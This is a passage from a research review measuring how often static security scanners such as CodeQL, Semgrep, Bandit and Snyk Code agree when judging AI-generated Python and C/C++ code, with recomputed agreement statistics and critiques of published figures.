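| `run("tar -czf backup.tar.gz " + folder, shell=True)`, import missing | B604, medium | insecure | insecure | secure |
| `subprocess.run("/bin/ls *", shell=True)` | B602, low | insecure | secure | secure |
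| `subprocess.run(["tar", "-czf", "backup.tar.gz", folder])` | B603 and B607, low | insecure | secure | secure |

A scanner's documentation isn't always a reliable guide to its behaviour. Bandit's documentation gives medium severity to a fixed command with special shell characters, such as the asterisk in the `ls` command. But Bandit's code rates these calls only low or high, and it rates this one low. A researcher who relied on the documentation and set the threshold at medium would wrongly expect this call to count.

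The last call in the table is the usual repair for `archive`. It passes the folder name as a separate argument without using a shell, so a semicolon in the name can't start another command. GitHub marks the same repair of its `download` function as "OK". Bandit reports two low-severity findings for the `archive` repair, one because it starts another program and one because `tar` is not a full file path. According to Bandit's description of *B603*, calls of this type aren't vulnerable to shell injection, but checking the input is still recommended. If a study counts every finding, learning to make this repair doesn't improve a model's score.

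Other companies that reuse a rule may also disagree with its severity. GitLab runs its own code scanning service, and its proposal *Lower the severity of sast-rule python/exec/\*.yml* calls a rule derived from B602 "overly alarming" because the rule flags external commands even when no user input is involved. Lowering the severity would not change the number of findings, but it could lower the insecure-code rate in any study that counts only findings above a severity threshold.

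### New versions and repaired rules

Corrections to a scanner's rules can change its results for old code. Sun and colleagues used 12 task-specific queries from earlier benchmarks of secure code generation. The original researchers had inspected the queries by hand and reported one false positive and one false negative to the CodeQL team, which fixed both. Sun and colleagues started with the corrected queries, so a study that used the older ones could get a different rate for identical samples. A study that changed CodeQL versions, as the replication by Majdinasab and colleagues did, could also get a different rate.

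Sajadi and colleagues reviewed 500 of CodeQL's false positives on Java code, then edited the queries to exclude the patterns they had found. The edited queries removed 409 of the 500. Across the full results of the ten queries, they removed about 16% of the false positives, but also seven of the 56 correct results. Scanning the same code with the original and edited queries would therefore give different findings, even with the same CodeQL engine.

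Repaired rules still produce errors. Sun and colleagues checked 40 generated programs by hand, half of which CodeQL had flagged, and found that it had wrongly flagged one and missed weaknesses in two. They calculate a precision of 95% and a recall of 90.5%, but that recall applies to a sample in which half the programs are flagged. On their main set of tasks, CodeQL flagged only about 30% of the programs from the six unmodified models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. If the same error rates held there, CodeQL would miss weaknesses in 7% of all programs and correctly flag 28.5%, for a recall of about 80%. This estimate is very uncertain, since two misses among 20 unflagged programs are compatible with a true miss rate between about 1% and 32%.

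### Errors of fact and differences of definition

Scanners can disagree because one of them analyzes the program's behavior incorrectly or because their rules define a weakness differently. More accurate analysis won't resolve the second kind of disagreement.

The program that CodeQL wrongly flagged in the study by Sun and colleagues is an error of fact. In simplified form, it is:

```
char buf[100];
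double x = ((double) rand()) / RAND_MAX;
sprintf(buf, "%.2f", x);
```

`sprintf` writes text into a reserved piece of memory without checking that it fits, so it is a common cause of overflows. But here `x` is always between 0 and 1, so the program writes a short number such as 0.53 into space for 100 characters, which isn't an overflow under any reasonable definition.

Pattern rules make similar errors. Semgrep's advice on command injection in Python includes `shlex.quote`, a function that makes text safe to use in a shell command. If a programmer applied it to `folder` in the original `archive` function, a semicolon in the folder name would no longer start a new command. But the command would still not be a fixed string, so Semgrep's pattern rule and Bandit's B602 would report it as before.

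Bandit and CodeQL disagree about the plain `archive` function, without this repair, because they define a weakness differently, not because either is wrong about the program. The shell will run whatever `folder` contains. Bandit's rule treats that as a weakness in itself, while CodeQL's default query requires evidence that an outsider controls the input.

Definitions matter even more when the task requires the risky call. In an example from Dai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with CodeGuard+ is prompted to write a function that runs "the provided backup shell script" and logs the result. The generated code checks that the file exists, then runs it with `subprocess.run(['bash', script_name])`. CodeQL reports nothing, even with the extended queries for CWE-78. The researchers count this as a miss because the function runs a user's script without checking it for malicious commands.

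That is a debatable use of CWE-78. Python passes the script's name as a single argument, so nothing in the name can add another command. The script's contents could do harm, but any correct solution has to run the script because the user asked for a function that does so. Judging by Bandit's source code, it would report two low-severity findings here, as it does for the repaired `archive`, so whether the sample counts as insecure depends on the severity threshold. A similar problem comes up when a task needs a server that other machines can reach and a scanner flags servers that accept outside connections.

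Sajadi and colleagues provide some evidence on how common each type of disagreement is, though only for Java code written by people. They reviewed 500 false positives from CodeQL, 50 from each of ten queries, and found that the query had usually matched the pattern it was meant to find. In 215 cases (43%), the alert was false mainly because of something in the code, such as a check that made the input safe or a lock that the program did release. In the other 285 (57%), the main reason was how the code was used, such as in a test or an internal tool, or with input that only trusted people could control. In one case, data from a web request determined a file path, as CodeQL reported, but only administrators could send the request. Because the researchers sampled each query equally, the percentages don't describe CodeQL's findings in general.

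Generated functions usually come without this information. The plain version of `archive` could end up in a test, behind an administrator's login or on a public website. Anyone who labels it must assume one of these settings, and the choice affects how accurate a scanner appears.

Two manual checks of CodeQL gave very different results. Sun and colleagues checked 20 programs that CodeQL had not flagged and found a weakness in two. Dai and colleagues checked a random sample of code from Mistral-7B, trained with a method called SVEN to write safer code, and found weaknesses in 19 of the 40 programs that CodeQL had not flagged. The models and tasks differed, and Sun and colleagues used queries chosen for the weaknesses in their tasks. Dai and colleagues also treat a function's parameters as untrusted, as the backup script shows. If they had assumed that only trusted code would call these functions,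 they would probably have counted some of the 19 misses as correct results.

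## Measured agreement on Python code: CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit

Manual checks of 20 or 40 programs cover too few to compare scanners with much confidence. Firouzi and Ghafari had people label 1,080 Python programs and compared the labels with the results of CodeQL and Semgrep.

### CodeQL and Semgrep on code from GPT-4o

The programs came from an earlier experiment by Bruni and colleagues, who tried different ways of prompting OpenAI's GPT models for secure code. The safest combination was GPT-4o with RCI, a technique in which the model criticises its own program and then rewrites it. Firouzi and Ghafari used the programs this combination had produced for 108 tasks from the SecurityEval and LLMSecEval benchmarks, with ten programs per task. Each task involved a weakness on MITRE's top-25 list.

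One reviewer read all 1,080 programs and decided whether each contained its task's target weakness. A second reviewer independently checked 108 of them, one per task, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.94. They settled disagreements by discussion or left them to a faculty expert. They labelled 39% of the programs vulnerable and 61% secure.

| | Share of samples flagged | Recall | Precision | F-measure |
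|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 20% | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Semgrep | 40% | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Flagged by both | – | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

Recall is the share of vulnerable samples that a scanner flags. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either one is low.

Semgrep flagged nothing in 60% of the samples, and the reviewers judged 61% secure. A study that used only Semgrep would have reported nearly the right rate of insecure code, but mostly by luck, because Semgrep missed about 194 vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged about 210 secure ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out.

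The published percentages are enough to estimate how often the two scanners agreed. About 421 samples (39% of 1,080) were vulnerable. CodeQL's recall of 0.34 means that it flagged about 143 of those, and its precision of 0.67 means that these 143 were about two thirds of everything it flagged, or 214 samples. The same steps give 437 samples for Semgrep and 166 for both. Subtraction gives the rest of the table. These counts are calculated from rounded figures and do not appear in the paper:

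| | Semgrep flags it | Semgrep does not |
|---|---|---|
| **CodeQL flags it** | 166 (126 vulnerable) | 48 (17 vulnerable) |
| **CodeQL does not** | 271 (101 vulnerable) | 595 (177 vulnerable) |

The two scanners agree on 761 of the 1,080 samples, or about 70%. Both flagged only about a third of the samples that at least one of them flagged (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.34). Kappa is about 0.33, but it could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.38 because the published figures are rounded.

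Part of the disagreement arises because Semgrep flagged twice as many samples as CodeQL. Even if Semgrep had flagged every sample that CodeQL flagged, kappa would have been only 0.53. Semgrep flagged 78% of them but not the other 48, so the samples CodeQL flagged are not simply a subset of those Semgrep flagged.

The scanners agreed on 761 samples, but both were wrong on about 217 of them, mostly because they missed the weakness. Neither scanner reported anything in one program where GPT-4o tried to restrict a redirect to pages on example.com. The code checked the address as text without checking which host it pointed to. An attacker can put "example.com" before an @ sign and their own domain after it, and the browser will go to the attacker's site.

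The published figures are not fully consistent. In the table above, CodeQL gave the correct verdict on about 68% of samples and Semgrep on about 63%, but Firouzi and Ghafari report 61% for CodeQL and 65% for Semgrep, which reverses their order. The differences are too large to be rounding errors, so the table is only approximate. The scanners do poorly by either set of figures, since a scanner that never flagged anything would have been right on 61% of these samples.

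The scanners' precision may be higher than the table suggests, because the reviewers looked only for each program's target weakness, while the scanners often reported others. If a scanner correctly flagged a hard-coded password in a program written to test for SQL injection, that finding could count as a false alarm.

The model had also already reviewed and revised its own code. This probably removed some of the obvious mistakes, which scanners find most easily, so recall might be higher on unrevised model code. Each task has ten samples, often with similar code, so a single rule can determine the result for all ten. This makes the results less certain than they would be with 1,080 unrelated programs.

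### Four scanners on 500 short programs

In an earlier experiment with more scanners, Cotroneo and colleagues ran CodeQL, Bandit, Semgrep and PyT on the same 500 programs in 2024 to compare them with their own scanner, DeVAIC. PyT uses taint analysis to trace data from web frameworks such as Flask and Django. Four AI systems, all now out of date, wrote 125 programs each: Google Gemini, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Microsoft Copilot (GPT-4) and GitHub Copilot (GPT-4). Most of the programs were only a few lines long.

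Three people with backgrounds in security independently labelled every program and disagreed on about 2%. After discussing those, they counted 271 of the 500 programs (54%) as vulnerable. They looked for any weakness, while the reviewers of the GPT-4o code looked only for a target weakness.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Accuracy | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 40% |
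| CodeQL | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Semgrep | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 35% |
| PyT | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 5% |
| DeVAIC | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 51% |

The F1 score is the F-measure used above, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The paper does not report the flag rates, but they can be calculated from its precision and recall. Here the published accuracies are consistent with the other figures.

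DeVAIC's scores call for caution because its developers ran the test. They derived some of its rules from SecurityEval, which also supplied some of the test prompts, so DeVAIC had an advantage on this code. But they also added missing import lines to 65 incomplete programs before running the other scanners, which probably helped those scanners. The comparison among the other four scanners is easier to trust because the developers had little reason to favour any of them.

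CodeQL and Semgrep had about the same recall here as on the GPT-4o code (0.39 and 0.34 for CodeQL, 0.58 and 0.54 for Semgrep). Both had higher precision here, especially Semgrep, whose precision was 0.91 compared with 0.52 on the GPT-4o code. Some of the increase is because more of the programs were vulnerable, which left fewer chances for a false alarm. But Semgrep also flagged a smaller share of the secure programs, about 7% here compared with 32% in the GPT-4o experiment, while CodeQL flagged 8% and 11%. This is probably because the labels here covered every weakness, so correctly finding a weakness other than the targeted one didn't count as a false alarm. Semgrep may also have run with different rules in the two experiments.

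The scanner with the highest recall depended on which system had written the code. On Gemini's programs, Bandit had a recall of 0.70 and Semgrep 0.55. On ChatGPT's programs, both had 0.69, and on Microsoft Copilot's, Semgrep had 0.58 and Bandit 0.51. CodeQL's recall ranged from 0.26 on GitHub Copilot's programs to 0.54 on ChatGPT's. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there were only 68 vulnerable programs per system on average.

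The labellers found 35 types of weakness. CodeQL flagged programs with 22 of them, Semgrep 21, Bandit 18 and PyT eight. CodeQL covered more types than Bandit but flagged fewer vulnerable programs, about 106 compared with 168. These counts of types overstate what the scanners detected, because many programs had several weaknesses and a scanner that flagged a program for one of them was counted as covering the others too.

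Cotroneo and colleagues do not report how often two scanners flagged the same program, and the accuracy scores allow a wide range of answers. Bandit and Semgrep had nearly the same accuracy, 73% and 74%. Bandit flagged about 168 of the 271 vulnerable programs and Semgrep about 157, so the number flagged by both could be anything from 54 to 157. With false alarms included, the two scanners could have agreed on 47% to 95% of the 500 programs.

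### Bandit and Semgrep in two studies

Two studies from 2026 give enough detail to calculate agreement between Bandit and Semgrep on individual samples. They ended up with very different results.

*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether models write less secure code when a prompt mentions an industry such as healthcare or nuclear power. It ran both scanners on 4,152 Python samples from six models released in 2024 or 2025: Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Mistral Large 3. The samples covered nine tasks, each with its own target weakness, and any finding from either scanner counted.

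| Task | Both flag | Only Bandit | Only Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 315 | 95 | 0 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 48 | 17 | 0 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| The other six tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **363** | **152** | **0** |

Neither scanner flagged the other 3,637 samples. That gives a percent agreement of 96%, a Jaccard overlap of 0.70 and a kappa of 0.81, much higher than for CodeQL and Semgrep on the GPT-4o code. Semgrep found nothing in these samples that Bandit missed.

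However, most of this agreement is about which tasks lead to findings, not which samples within a task are insecure. Both scanners flagged most of the deserialization samples and nothing in six other tasks, which alone produces a high kappa. Within the deserialization task, kappa drops to between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on how many of the task's samples came from DeepSeek R1, which often returned no code. In the path traversal task, kappa is 0 because Semgrep flagged nothing. Bandit's 40 findings there may not be about path traversal, since they come from its rule B108, which looks for hard-coded temporary folders such as `/tmp`.

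The six tasks without findings would be reassuring if the code in them were secure. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran reviewed 90 of these samples, 15 from each task, and found 24 that were vulnerable. They had initially agreed on 83% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.62, and discussed the rest. The misses were concentrated in two tasks:

| Task | Vulnerable samples, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 14 |
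| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 7 |
| Weak randomness (CWE-330) | 2 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 1 |
| Certificate validation (CWE-295) | 0 |
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 0 |

Bandit and Semgrep agreed on all 15 cross-site scripting samples and were wrong on 14 of them. A researcher who saw only the two scanners' results would have had no disagreement to suggest an error.

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit on 163 Python programs generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. Semgrep flagged 14 programs and Bandit flagged five. The paper's combined total implies that both tools flagged the same two programs, Semgrep alone flagged 12, Bandit alone flagged three, and neither flagged the other 146. Blain and Noiseux had a commercial interest in the comparison because they founded Cobalt AI, and the paper promotes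 the company's analysis software over existing scanners.

The table below compares the three sets of samples for which agreement can be calculated. "First" and "second" refer to the order in which the scanners are named.

| Study | Scanners | Samples | Both | Only first | Only second | Neither | Percent agreement | Jaccard overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL, Semgrep | 1,080 | 166 | 48 | 271 | 595 | 70% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
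| Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran | Bandit, Semgrep | 4,152 | 363 | 152 | 0 | 3,637 | 96% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Blain and Noiseux | Bandit, Semgrep | 163 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 146 | 91% | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Kappa between Bandit and Semgrep was 0.81 in one study and 0.17 in the other, and the studies also differed on which scanner flagged more samples. Different settings may explain some of this. Blain and Noiseux counted only Bandit findings of medium severity or higher, but ran all of Semgrep's rule sets. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran set Bandit's confidence threshold to low and used Semgrep's automatic rule selection.

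The tasks probably matter at least as much. Unsafe deserialization accounts for 315 of the 363 samples that both scanners flagged in the larger study. It often involves a few well-known Python functions that are easy to write rules for. The smaller study used prompts for code that handled passwords, random numbers, database queries, file paths and shell commands. It found little overlap, but its kappa is very uncertain because only two samples were flagged by both scanners.

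There is therefore no single level of agreement between Bandit and Semgrep that a researcher could apply to a new benchmark. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) reports that at least one of the two scanners flagged 701 of 1,355 Python files, but this combined count alone does not show how often they agreed.

### CodeQL and Bandit

Studies of generated Python code usually pair CodeQL with Bandit, as *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) does, but the evidence on how often these two tools agree is weaker than for the other two pairs. The precision and recall that Cotroneo and colleagues report are consistent with agreement on anywhere from 36% to 85% of their 500 programs.

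Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, give a more direct indication of agreement, though only for individual findings. They searched GitHub for files whose comments or project descriptions credited an AI tool and collected 419 in Python and 314 in JavaScript. GitHub Copilot had written the code in 672 of the 733 files, and Amazon's CodeWhisperer and Codeium the rest, mostly in 2022 and 2023. They scanned every file with CodeQL, then the Python files with Bandit and the JavaScript files with ESLint, a general code checker to which they had added security rules.

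The researchers counted a file as insecure if either scanner reported a weakness that held up when two of them checked it. They found 124 insecure Python files (29.5%), with 387 weaknesses in total. Before the check, they had removed duplicate findings, which both scanners had reported. There were only 14 duplicates for CodeQL and Bandit, and two for CodeQL and ESLint.

Fourteen duplicates against 387 confirmed weaknesses is an overlap of about 4%. The figure is rough because the researchers may have later discarded some of the 14 as false alarms. It also understates how often the scanners flagged the same file, since they can do so for different reasons. The researchers ran CodeQL's largest suite, which includes code-quality queries. Their list of weaknesses includes 30 uses of uninitialised variables and seven pieces of dead code, which a security scanner like Bandit isn't designed to find.

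Still, the small number of duplicates suggests that CodeQL and Bandit mostly find different things. In a study that counts findings from either scanner, as this one did, dropping one would remove many of the reported weaknesses. The number of insecure files might fall by less, because 65 of the 124 had more than one weakness.

Fu and colleagues also show why it is risky to compare these scanners by CWE number. They replaced the number Bandit had assigned in 55 of 235 cases. For example, Bandit reports starting a program without its full file path as command injection (CWE-78). The researchers moved these findings to CWE-427, which covers cases where an attacker can influence where the system looks for a program. An automatic comparison using Bandit's numbers would have matched these findings with CodeQL's findings for command injection, which is a different mistake.

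Two scanners can disagree about how much code is insecure and still agree about which code is safer on average. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) used Bandit and CodeQL to compare ways of asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for Python programs. CodeQL found fewer weaknesses, but the pattern across techniques was similar. With both scanners, code written with RCI had the lowest rate of weaknesses, and code from prompts that asked the model to take on a persona had the highest, apart from the plain baseline prompt. This agreement is useful for studies that only rank techniques, but scanners could produce similar rankings while flagging different programs.

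### Missing comparisons

No study has turned up that reports sample-by-sample agreement among three or more of CodeQL, Semgrep, Bandit and SonarQube on AI-generated Python code, although one may exist. Cotroneo and colleagues must have had the data to calculate this for three of the tools, but they published only each tool's scores against the human labels. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) ran all four on one set of Python files to find a baseline for language models that review code, not to test model-written code.

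Model coverage is also limited. Agreement between CodeQL and Semgrep can be calculated for only one model, GPT-4o, and only for code that it revised after criticising its own work. Bandit and Semgrep can be compared on code from ten models, but these include no OpenAI model newer than GPT-4o, no Anthropic model newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no Gemini model newer than 2.5 Flash and no version of Grok. Code from newer models could change the results even if the scanners stayed the same. If newer models make fewer easily recognised mistakes, such as unsafe deserialization, most of the samples on which Bandit and Semgrep agreed in the largest comparison would disappear.

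## Measured agreement on C and C++ code

C and C++ leave memory management to the programmer, so typical mistakes in these languages, such as writing past the end of a buffer or overflowing an integer, differ from those in Python. There are also fewer measurements of agreement between scanners. Studies often run several scanners but publish only a total for each one or for all of them combined. Santos Galeano, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues ran Flawfinder and Cppcheck, another free scanner, on 36 C programs generated by Codestral, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B in *Are We There Yet?*, but report only the scanners' combined total of 66 findings.

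### CodeQL, Snyk Code and CodeShield

For *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) wrote 84 prompts based on MITRE's lists of weaknesses in C and C++ and gave each one to ten models twice. The first time, the system prompt (a standing instruction given before the task) was "You are a helpful assistant." The second time, it described the model as good at writing secure code. The models, all from 2023 or 2024, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and eight open models with 3 to 22 billion parameters, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B.

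Three tools scanned the files: CodeQL, with its extended security suite; Snyk Code, a commercial scanner; and CodeShield, a free tool from Meta that detects insecure code in models' answers. Snyk Code had 31 rules for C and C++, and CodeShield had 23. The file counts below are sums over the ten models.

| | CodeQL | Snyk Code | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct CWE entries, plain prompt | 37 | 10 | 3 |
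| Distinct CWE entries, security prompt | 29 | 12 | 2 |
| Files flagged, plain prompt (of 836) | 187 (22.4%) | at most 90 (10.8%) | 36 (4.3%) |
| Files flagged, security prompt (of 810) | 181 (22.3%) | at most 85 (10.5%) | 43 (5.3%) |

The security prompt reduced the number of distinct CWE entries that CodeQL reported and slightly increased the number that Snyk Code reported. It did not change the share of files that CodeQL flagged.

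Snyk Code's true share is unknown because the paper's table for it repeats CodeQL's counts of vulnerable files for every model. This looks like a copying error, since the table lists 28 vulnerable Gemini files with the plain prompt, but Snyk Code had no findings in any Gemini file. The upper limits above are based on the number of findings, because 90 findings can't be in more than 90 files.

CodeQL's share is probably too low, because Shahid and colleagues divide by all generated files, including those that didn't compile. Most of the files that failed to compile came from Gemini, Llama 2 and Code Llama. They published lists of these files with the code but give no total in the paper.

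The scanners disagreed most about Gemini. CodeQL flagged 51 of Gemini's 161 files, while Snyk Code flagged none. Most of CodeQL's findings in those files were for CWE-252, ignoring a function's return value. In C, that value often indicates whether the function worked, so a program that ignores it may continue with data it never received. CodeQL reported this weakness 422 times across all models, far more often than any unrelated one, and Snyk Code never reported it. CodeQL's rate would be much lower in a study that didn't count ignored return values as security flaws.

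Shahid and colleagues don't report how often two scanners flagged the same file. CodeQL flagged 368 files and CodeShield 79, so even if CodeQL flagged all 79 of CodeShield's files, their Jaccard overlap would be 0.21 and their kappa 0.30, the highest values possible. The scanners' full reports are public, so other researchers could calculate the actual figures.

### Why counting CWE entries is misleading

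A count of distinct CWE entries gives a weakness that appears once the same weight as one that appears 400 times. When CodeQL's count fell from 37 to 29, nine entries disappeared and one was added. At least seven of the nine had only one finding each. Three of those seven (CWE-192, CWE-197 and CWE-681) concern conversions between numeric types and appear once each in CodeGemma's files, so they may be a single finding labelled with three CWE numbers. Meanwhile, CodeQL's findings for CWE-120, copying data without checking its size, rose from 59 to 68 with the security prompt.

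Snyk Code's increase from 10 to 12 is just as fragile. Three entries appeared (a hard-coded encryption key, weak encryption and releasing the same memory twice) and one disappeared. The new entries account for only five findings, and Snyk Code's total fell from 90 to 85.

The count also depends on how each company labels its rules. CodeQL's results for four file-path entries (CWE-22, CWE-23, CWE-36 and CWE-73) match each other for every model and both prompts, probably because one rule carries all four numbers. Snyk Code reports only CWE-23 for this kind of mistake. The same file could therefore add four entries to CodeQL's count and one to Snyk Code's.

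The number of shared entries is no better as a measure of agreement between scanners. Shahid and colleagues report that CodeQL and Snyk Code share three entries, CodeQL and CodeShield share two, and all three scanners share none. The first number should be four, because the comparison apparently treated "CWE-023" and "CWE-23" as different weaknesses.

Two scanners that report the same CWE entry haven't necessarily flagged the same code. CodeQL reported integer overflow (CWE-190) 16 times and Snyk Code reported it 19 times, but mostly in code generated by different models or with different system prompts. Based on the counts for each model and prompt, at most four of these findings could be about the same mistakes.

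### Six scanners on 250 programs

Blain and Noiseux studied 87 C programs in addition to the 163 Python programs they scanned with Semgrep and Bandit. The same five models wrote all 250 programs. Blain and Noiseux compared six scanners with COBALT, their own company's tool, which flagged 162 of the 250, including 80 of the 87 in C.

For 90 of the 162, COBALT's finding had support from Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The other 72 findings rested on pattern matching alone. Blain and Noiseux ran three experiments:

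| Experiment | Scanner | Programs scanned | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Semgrep | 87 C, 163 Python | 2 C, 14 Python |
| 1 | Bandit | 163 Python | 5 |
| 2 | Cppcheck | 87 C | 0 |
| 2 | Clang Static Analyzer | 87 C | 0 |
| 2 | FlawFinder | 87 C | 4 |
| 3 | CodeQL | 68 C, 22 Python (all with solver support) | 0 |

Cppcheck and Clang Static Analyzer flagged none of the 87 C programs, so their percent agreement is 100%. Jaccard overlap and kappa are undefined because both formulas then divide zero by zero. CodeQL also flagged none of the 68 C programs it scanned, so all three scanners agreed on those. If even a few of COBALT's findings are correct, the scanners agreed partly because they missed the same flaws, as Bandit and Semgrep did with cross-site scripting in Python.

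Static analyzers also disagree on code that no language model wrote. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) describes a C file with several known bugs, including reads and writes outside an array and a memory leak. The analyzers Cppcheck and Infer reported nothing. Clang-tidy found the memory leak, but IKOS, the most rigorous of the analyzers on this file, missed it.

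Semgrep flagged two C programs for using `strcat`, a function that joins two strings without checking that the result fits. FlawFinder flagged two programs for the same function in the same task, probably the same two, and another two for weak random numbers. COBALT reported an integer overflow in a length calculation in the two programs that Semgrep flagged. Semgrep and COBALT therefore both classed these programs as insecure, but for different reasons.

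Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 7.6% of the programs, a figure Blain and Noiseux report as the combined rate for all six scanners. Including the two programs FlawFinder flagged for weak random numbers raises the rate to at least 8.4%. CodeQL's flag rate for the whole set is unknown because Blain and Noiseux ran it only on the 90 programs with solver support.

COBALT isn't a neutral standard for judging the other scanners, and no human reviewers labelled the programs. The published counts imply COBALT reported nothing in eight of the 19 programs that Semgrep or Bandit flagged, although the paper's text says all 19 overlapped with COBALT's results. In each of the eight, either COBALT missed a weakness or the other scanners raised a false alarm.

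### What the solver proves

Blain and Noiseux call the 90 solver-backed findings "formally proven exploitable". Their main example is a line that reserves memory for `n` whole numbers:

```
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes four bytes. COBALT uses Z3 to check whether any 32-bit value of `n` makes `n × 4` smaller than `n`. One such value is 1,073,741,825 (2³⁰ + 1). Four times that is 4,294,967,300, which doesn't fit in 32 bits, so the result wraps around to 4. The program would reserve four bytes for more than a billion numbers and then write far past the end of that memory.

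The arithmetic is correct, but the formula covers only the multiplication. It lets `n` take any value, whether or not an attacker could supply that value to the program. Z3 would return the same result for every program with this multiplication, so the solver adds little to the pattern match that selected the line. The overflow also would not occur on most current systems. They calculate memory sizes with 64 bits, which can hold 4,294,967,300, so the program would request about 4 GB.

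Some of the findings are real flaws. Blain and Noiseux wrote test programs to trigger seven of them, and six succeeded. Two wrote past the end of reserved memory, one read outside an array, and one requested more memory than the checking tool allowed. The other two cracked a password hash and performed an SQL injection, although the paper's introduction describes all six as memory corruption crashes. Seven hand-picked cases can't show how many of the 90 findings an attacker could exploit.

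CodeQL's zero also calls for caution. Blain and Noiseux describe this overflow as "structurally undetectable" for scanners that trace data through a program. But CodeQL reported integer overflow 16 times in the code that Shahid and colleagues scanned, apparently almost always together with CWE-789, reserving memory without limiting the size. Those programs probably read the size from a user, which would have given CodeQL an untrusted source to trace. One of Blain and Noiseux's prompts asks for a single C function that "reads n integers from a file descriptor". If `n` is a parameter of that function, the code contains no evidence that an outsider controls it.

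### Scanners, sanitizers and a model checker on C++

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, collected 8,918 C++ solutions to 851 programming-contest tasks. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B wrote 7,223 of them, and people wrote the other 1,695. The researchers ran two scanners, Cppcheck and clang-tidy, and two other kinds of tool that check programs in different ways:

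- Sanitizers are checks that the compiler adds to a program. They report memory errors and invalid arithmetic while the program runs on test inputs.
- ESBMC is a bounded model checker. It translates a program into formulas and uses a solver to search for an input that causes an error, following each loop for a limited number of rounds (here ten).

| Share of programs flagged | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | People |
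|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck | 45.6% | 33.7% | 36.5% | 45.1% |
| clang-tidy | 27.7% | 33.6% | 29.7% | 59.2% |
| Sanitizers (of programs that compiled) | 8.6% | 9.6% | 9.8% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC (of programs with a verdict) | 52.2% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 60.1% |

Cppcheck flagged Gemma's code most often and Llama's least often among the three models, while clang-tidy did the reverse. Mahmud and colleagues don't report how many programs both scanners flagged. Based on the totals, the Jaccard overlap could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.79. The released data include each tool's result for every program, so the exact value would be easy to calculate.

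Most of Cppcheck's findings were about code quality, so these flag rates don't measure how many programs were insecure. The quality findings may also explain why Cppcheck flagged 38% of the models' programs here but none of the 87 C programs in the COBALT comparison, even though Blain and Noiseux had enabled all its checks. They probably counted only security findings.

Mahmud and colleagues do report agreement between the sanitizers and ESBMC. They give two values, 0.066 and 0.087, and both are Jaccard overlaps. Neither measures agreement between Cppcheck and clang-tidy. The first value covers the 4,962 programs that ran on at least one test:

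| | ESBMC reports an error | ESBMC does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanitizers report an error** | 120 | 537 |
| **Sanitizers do not** | 1,160 | 3,145 |

ESBMC and the sanitizers both flagged 120 of the 1,817 programs that at least one of them flagged, an overlap of 0.066. But ESBMC reached no verdict on 438 of the 537 programs that only the sanitizers flagged, mostly because it ran out of time or couldn't parse the code. Excluding every program without a verdict leaves 2,162 programs and raises the overlap to 0.087.

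Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is −0.06 for the larger set and −0.02 for the smaller one, so the two methods agreed no more often than expected by chance. Among programs with a verdict, ESBMC flagged 55% of those in which the sanitizers had found an error and 60% of those in which they had not.

In one of Gemma's programs, ESBMC found that `n - 1` overflows if `n` is the lowest possible integer. No public test used that value, so the sanitizers reported nothing. ESBMC accepts any input, including values that the contest rules exclude, so many of the errors it reports may never occur in a valid run. As with COBALT's formula, the solver's answer is correct, but the input may be impossible in practice.

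In the other program, a counter overflowed after more than two billion iterations of a loop. The sanitizers caught the overflow on three of the eight tests. ESBMC checked only the first ten iterations and reported no error.

ESBMC's coverage also varied with who wrote the code. At first, it couldn't parse any program that used a convenient but non-standard header file, which appeared in 84% of the human solutions and none of Gemma's. After the researchers edited the programs to fix this and two smaller problems, the share with a verdict rose from 22% to 40% overall, with 59% for the human solutions and 33% for Gemma's. Two ESBMC runs with the same settings also gave different results for more than 500 programs, because whether a program times out depends on how busy the computer is.

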